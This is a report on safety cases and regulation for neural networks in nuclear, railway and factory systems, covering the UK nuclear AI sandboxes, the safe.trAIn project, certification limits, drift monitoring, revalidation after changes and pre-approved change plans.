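In a regulatory sandbox, companies can try out a safety argument on regulators before any decision depends on it. ONR and the Environment Agency ran a pilot sandbox for nuclear AI in 2023 and described it in their *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Adelard drafted mock safety cases for two proposed systems. One would help find defects in plant structures, which human inspectors detect about 90% of the time. The other would control or supervise robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed container for handling highly radioactive material.

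The group didn't think anyone could currently put a reliability figure on an AI component, and worried that trying to would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level (SIL) had also failed. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the group advised assuming that it will happen, by setting its probability to 1.

This rule can make a design miss its safety target. In the guided vehicle study that HSE funded, drift was estimated to cause 10⁻⁶ collisions a year, a tenth of the target. If the anomaly detector and the separate lidar AI are each given a probability of failure of 1, the estimate rises to 10⁻³, 100 times the target. The designers would then need conventional protection to make up the difference.

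The group's most important change was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. The safety case would then rest mainly on the container's strength, which engineers know how to calculate.

The group saw a way to introduce AI gradually, starting with advice to a human and with systems that have no safety significance. It also recommended locking the algorithms. If a company moves a system to a new operation, it should assume that the old training data is inadequate until it can show otherwise. Some checks normally done in the supplier's factory may have to happen on site, because lighting and temperature can change the results.

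### The second sandbox

The second sandbox finished in March 2026, and HSE also took part. ONR counted more than 20 participants from ten organisations. Four companies brought real proposals. The discussions used three claims: that the requirements are good enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them.

| Application | What the network does | Target | What else could catch a mistake |
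|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | Sorts films into cleared and defective; a second network decides which defects need action | 90% probability of detecting defects that need action, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with those defects and a sample of the others |
| Waste sludge | Estimates from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is | At least two of every three drops right | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the container |
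| Waste sorting | Picks out particular items by sight | Match the manual process, which makes no sorting errors | A gamma detector checks the items the network picks out |

A network that detects 29 out of 29 independent defects meets the weld target, but well-made welds have few defects, so the developers may need images from other applications or synthetic ones. ONR also records that the developers trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds. Such a test can't measure how often the network would reject a good weld.

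The radiographer's sampling catches very few of the defects that the network misses. Suppose the network misses 10% of the serious defects, and the radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared films and finds 90% of the defects in them. The share missed falls only from 10% to about 9.6%. Sampling is still a reasonable way to notice that the network has got worse.

The waste sorter has a similar problem. Its network currently detects about 80% of the items. If the gamma detector checks only what the network picks out, it will catch wrong picks but not the items the network misses. The company would need another check on the rest of the waste to match an error-free manual process.

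ONR found no fundamental reason why these approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging for the companies, but it isn't approval. A separate regulatory team would decide whether each system is safe enough, which depends on its detailed design. In some cases, the network's role was small enough for other steps to limit the harm from its mistakes.

The numerical targets seem to conflict with the 2023 conclusion that nobody could put a figure on an AI component's reliability. One way to reconcile them is to treat the 90% as a test score that helps decide whether the network is useful, but not to enter it in the safety case as a probability of future failure.

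The participants also discussed suppliers. A licensee stays legally responsible for a system it buys, but the supplier may regard its training data as a trade secret, and few people in the nuclear industry could judge the data anyway. Both problems are probably worse for an ordinary factory.

### A driverless train on paper

In the safe.trAIn project, German railway companies and researchers developed a safety case for a neural network that detects obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to the research organisation Fraunhofer. Zeller and Schnitzer, in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe the difficulty as linking machine learning to the railway's approval process in a practical way. According to safe.trAIn (2025), the railway sector lacked a safety standard for AI perception, clear requirements for assessing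 it, and established tools.

The project organised some of its evidence around known problems with AI instead of stages of development. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through three of these problems for the train: inaccurate labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness. For each, the developers set a goal, break it down into checkable requirements, and choose methods that produce the evidence.

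The list of concerns makes a familiar problem harder to forget than it is under AMLAS, but it might omit an unfamiliar one. The paper's aim of demonstrating the "absence" of each concern also seems too ambitious, because two annotators who agree on 99% of the labels may still both have overlooked the same dark figure beside the track.

Testing companies from Germany's TÜV group were partners in the project and prepared a conceptual assessment (Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn*). The driverless system was also a concept, which the project validated in a virtual test field (DIN's *safe.trAIn*). The assessors therefore examined whether this kind of argument could work, but didn't approve a train. As project partners, they also weren't an outside body judging a finished product.

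A related project, AutomatedTrain, ran real trains on an easier task, automating trips to and from sidings without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h (Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents*). With the same brakes, a train at 120 km/h needs nine times the distance to stop that it needs at 40 km/h, so a slow train can use a camera with a much shorter range. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a driverless demonstration on the open rail network. The demonstration is good evidence that the task is technically feasible, but one successful trip gives almost no information about how often the system would miss an obstacle.

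### What would a certificate cover?

Neither the two sandboxes nor safe.trAIn produced a certificate for a neural network. It isn't clear whether any industrial product now on sale has a certificate that explicitly covers the trained weights of a network in a safety function. Certifiers would find it hard to issue one under IEC 61508 until TS 22440, its companion document on AI, is finished.

A certificate that covers everything except the neural network is much easier to get. An assessor can use ordinary methods to check the camera's electronics, its self-tests, the operating system and the code that runs the network. A brochure might describe the whole product as a "SIL 3 AI camera", and a buyer could reasonably conclude that it detects people with SIL 3 reliability.

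A network can fail dangerously far more often than the certified hardware. Suppose the hardware has 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. The network misses one person in 1,000, and somebody steps in front of the vehicle once every 24 hours. The network then fails dangerously about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is roughly 800 times as often as the hardware and too often even for SIL 1.

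Buyers should therefore read the description of the certified function. If the description is "detection of a standing or crouching adult within five metres, in at least 300 lux", and it identifies the version of the weights, the assessor has probably examined the network. If it is "image processing platform", the buyer still needs evidence about the network's failures to detect people. The assessor's report is more useful than the certificate because it should describe which tests the assessor accepted and what the certificate leaves out.

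### How would anyone notice that the network had got worse?

A safety case describes a machine at one moment. A scratched lens, new factory lamps or new staff uniforms can later cause drift even if nobody touches the network. Adelard points out that stating the limits of the operating conditions isn't enough, because performance also depends on how common each condition is. A move to night shifts could therefore raise the miss rate even if every image stays within the stated limits.

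Developers can make the network less sensitive to such changes by training it on a wider range of conditions, though Adelard warns that it may then be less accurate in the usual ones.

Monitoring a person detector is difficult because its own output doesn't show whom it has missed. The factory needs a second source, such as the laser scanner. Even then, misses accumulate slowly. Suppose one vehicle meets 50 people a week and its miss rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. On average, it would go from missing someone every 20 weeks to every four weeks, and several months could pass before the factory was sure that anything had changed. A supplier with 100 such vehicles would see misses rise from about 5 a week to 25, and could act within days. But if only one of the 100 sites had changed its lamps, the pooled figure would barely rise.

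Factories therefore also need to monitor things that change before the system misses people, such as brightness, contrast and the share of frames with low confidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) and the autonomous vehicle standard UL 4600 both describe a useful way to organise this. Engineers attach a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to individual parts of the safety case. A light sensor checks the assumption that Hall 2 has at least 300 lux, and a count of the scanner's disagreements with the camera checks the claim about missed people. When an indicator crosses its limit, the engineers know which part of the argument has failed.

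### What has to be repeated after a change?

Retraining a network to correct one error can introduce others, so developers need to retest more than what they meant to change. Adelard adds that even reordering the same training data can produce a significantly different network, and expects almost any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation of the trained model.

ONR's second sandbox concluded that "not every change requires complete revalidation". This sounds softer than the previous conclusion but is compatible with it, because ONR were discussing changes of every kind, including maintenance. The company has to assess what each change could affect. The assessment for the vehicle in Hall 2 might look like this.

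| Change | Evidence in doubt | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New brake pads of the same type | Stopping distance | Repeat the brake test |
| New lamps | Whether the data still match the hall | Compare new images with the old ones, test under the new lamps, retrain if necessary |
| New computer on the vehicle | Conversion of the weights, timing | Repeat the implementation checks and run the full test set |
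| New camera model | Almost everything based on images | Collect new test data and probably retrain |
| Retraining with 500 extra images | Every result for the old weights | Revalidate the network completely and review the hazard analysis |
| Move to another factory | The operating domain and the hazard analysis | Start again from the scoping stage |

A company can keep its safety case valid only if it knows exactly what it has installed. Adelard wants configuration control over the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. In practice, a developer could give each file a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. A technician can then confirm that the weights on the vehicle are the ones that passed the tests. The developer should also keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.

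Comparing two versions of a network by their total misses can be misleading. Suppose the old version missed 10 people in 3,000 test encounters and the new one missed 6. The new version may have corrected eight of the old misses and added four new ones. If all four new misses were people on ladders, whom the old version always detected, the factory might be right to refuse the update.

Retraining also uses up test data, because developers can't reuse the encounters they learned from. If each new version needs 2,995 fresh encounters without a miss, a supplier that updated its network four times a year would need 11,980 each year. This is a strong reason to release updates rarely, but if the supplier already knows how to correct a dangerous error, waiting leaves that error in use for longer.

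### Networks that keep learning

A network that keeps learning while it works can change every day, and nobody can repeat the tests that often. Adelard judges that showing every possible change to be safe is "likely to be infeasible in most cases", and would limit such systems to uses where the machine can tolerate anything the AI might do in future. The pilot by ONR and the Environment Agency reached much the same conclusion in 2023, accepting continuous learning only as an aid with no safety role.

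Continuous learning can also make a network worse at safety-critical tasks. TR 5469, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns in its introduction that continued learning may overemphasise common data and overlook rare but critical conditions. A vehicle that encounters 10,000 people walking for every one lying down could slowly get worse at detecting people lying down as it gets better at detecting walkers.

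York's network of fuzzy rules is a partial exception because its designers set limits that learning could not exceed. However, such limits don't help with a person detector.

### Could regulators approve changes in advance?

American medical regulators can approve some changes to a neural network in advance, a middle course between freezing the network and letting it learn freely. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may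 need a new review.

For the factory camera, a plan might let the supplier retrain the same network on images from additional indoor sites. Each new version would have to pass a test on new encounters, performing at least as well as before on every posture, and then run in shadow mode for a month before it controlled a brake. The plan wouldn't cover outdoor use, a faster vehicle or a different camera.

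Industrial regulators could borrow the idea but would have to adapt it to different systems. HSE doesn't approve most equipment before use, so there is usually no approval to attach a plan to. A factory and its supplier could instead put the plan in the purchase contract and the risk assessment. That would at least make them agree on the tests before either had a commercial reason to want a particular update to pass.

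Nuclear sites are a better fit, since licensees must already have arrangements to control modifications to existing plant. The proportionate impact assessment that ONR recommends would cover some of the same points. In the EU, a notified body could examine a plan along with the product. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer planned, but that doesn't settle whether a certificate for one set of weights would remain valid for the next.

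The harder problem is that a plan depends on its acceptance tests. If the supplier and the assessor can't agree on how to show that the first version is safe, they have no basis for approving later versions in advance. Advance approval therefore looks more promising for the weld reader, because a regulator could ask an independent party to keep a large store of unseen films and release some for each new version. The person detector would need about 3,000 newly staged encounters each time.
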